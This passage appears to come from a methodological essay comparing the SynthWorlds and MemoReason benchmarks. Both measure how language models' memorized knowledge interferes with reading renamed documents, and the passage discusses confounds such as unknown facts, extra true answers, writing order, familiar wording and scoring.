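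MemoReason offers some indirect evidence against the second possibility. If strange names made models more cautious, they should have done better on questions that the document can't answer, where the right reply is "Cannot be determined". On the reasoning questions of this kind, the nine models scored an average of 0.3 points lower with the strange names. Some models may still have become more cautious and others less, and the result doesn't show whether the models suspected a test. A direct experiment would label both versions as encyclopaedia articles, then label both as extracts from a novel.

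### Facts the model never knew and answers that don't count

A model can't lose a memory that it never had. If it has never learned where a minor painter was born, renaming the painter takes nothing away, and the question adds nothing to the gap. Suppose that a model knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions and that the gap over all 100 is 5 points. If the other 80 contribute nothing, the gap on the questions it knows is

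5 / 0.20 = 25 points

Averaging over facts a model has learned and facts it hasn't hides how much memory affects its answers about the learned ones. It also makes comparisons between models unreliable, because a model that has learned less will tend to have a smaller gap between its scores on the original and altered texts, even if it is no better at using the text.

In SynthWorlds, closed-book scores of about 20 with real names roughly indicate how much the models knew. MemoReason has no closed-book condition. A model has probably seen the famous subject of an article in training, but not necessarily every casualty figure and date in it. Testing each question closed-book would let researchers measure the gap separately for known and unknown answers. The test should use several wordings, because a model may recall a fact when asked one way but not another. It should also test each step of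 a multi-hop question, since a model that can't answer the whole question may still remember one of the facts.

Scoring creates a different problem when the real world contains more true answers than the text does. Suppose a page on Marie Curie mentions her daughter Irène but not her other daughter, Ève, and a question asks for the name of Curie's daughter. A model that answers "Ève" from memory is correct but gets no credit. In the renamed copy, the model has no second daughter to remember. The score on the real-named text therefore drops, and the gap between it and the renamed score becomes too small or even negative.

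Gu and colleagues' method for choosing questions doesn't fully prevent this. When several chains of facts start from the same entity and follow the same relations, the researchers keep at most one. This avoids near-duplicate questions, but the discarded chains may still lead to other correct answers. The method also can't exclude true answers that are missing from their pages. The human check of 30 pairs of questions found no ambiguous answers, but with a sample that small, up to about 10% of the questions could still be ambiguous.

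### Why SynthWorlds and MemoReason disagree

Given the right pages, all four models in SynthWorlds scored at least as well with invented names as with real ones. In MemoReason, all nine models scored lower with invented names. Differences between the models can't explain this, because two were tested in both. With renamed text, GPT-OSS-20B scored 10.3 points higher in SynthWorlds and 3.1 points lower in MemoReason, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 9.2 points higher and 3.4 points lower.

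| | SynthWorlds | MemoReason | Possible effect | Tested? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What changed | Names, and dates by a fixed shift; no quantities | Names, dates and quantities | Lowers MemoReason's renamed scores | Partly |
| Which text came first | The renamed page, by GPT-5-mini | The real article, by people | Conversion errors fall on opposite versions | No |
| Familiar wording | Newly written in both versions | Original probably in the training data | Raises MemoReason's real-named scores | No |
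| Instructions | Reason first; no ban on outside knowledge | Use only the document | More interference from memory in SynthWorlds | No |
| Scoring | Word overlap with one answer | Exact match, then a model judges the meaning | Lowers SynthWorlds' real-named scores | No |

Changed numbers are the best-supported explanation for the MemoReason results. Claude's errors on reasoning questions with changed answers more than tripled when only the numbers and dates were replaced. SynthWorlds contains no quantities and keeps every interval between dates the same, so it can't produce this kind of error. But the explanation is incomplete, because OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost accuracy when only the names changed, on questions whose answers stayed the same. Tighidet and colleagues also didn't test the GPT-OSS models on documents with only one kind of replacement, so it's unknown how much of those models' loss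 came from numbers.

Which version was written first could affect results on both benchmarks. In SynthWorlds, conversion errors such as the leftover name "Arathon" damage the real-named version. In MemoReason, a missed pronoun or an impossible total would damage the renamed one. The original text should therefore read better than the copy, and models did better on the original in both benchmarks. These results are consistent with an effect of writing order, but both teams checked their texts carefully and neither measured the effect. Faults in the text should also lower every model's score by roughly the same amount, so they poorly explain a gap that varies from 2.0 to 10.3 points within SynthWorlds.

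Many of the real-named documents in MemoReason may also have appeared in a model's training data in nearly the same words. That familiar wording could make them easier to follow, even if the model recalls none of the answers. The pages in SynthWorlds were new in both versions, so neither had this advantage. Rewording the MemoReason originals without changing their facts would show how much familiar wording matters.

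Gu and colleagues attribute their result to distraction by remembered facts. They asked the model to analyze the passages carefully but didn't tell it to ignore what it knows, which makes distraction more likely than it would be with MemoReason's prompt. They didn't test this explanation, although they had most of what they needed. If distraction caused the errors, many wrong answers about the real-named pages should match the same model's closed-book answers.

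Scoring probably also explains some of the result. In SynthWorlds, a shortened name such as "William I" loses a third of the credit, whereas the grader in MemoReason could accept it. GPT-5-mini would need to shorten about 6% of its answers this way to account for its whole 2.0-point gap. GPT-OSS-20B would need to shorten about 31% to account for its 10.3-point gap, which seems too high for scoring to be the only cause. A grader that judged meaning could rescore the existing answers without rerunning the models.

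MemoReason includes a version that replaces only the names, which is the closest match to SynthWorlds. Running the two GPT-OSS models on it, with the same prompt and scoring as in SynthWorlds, would remove three of the five differences in the table. If the models still did worse on the renamed documents, the likely causes would be the order of writing and the familiar wording of the originals.
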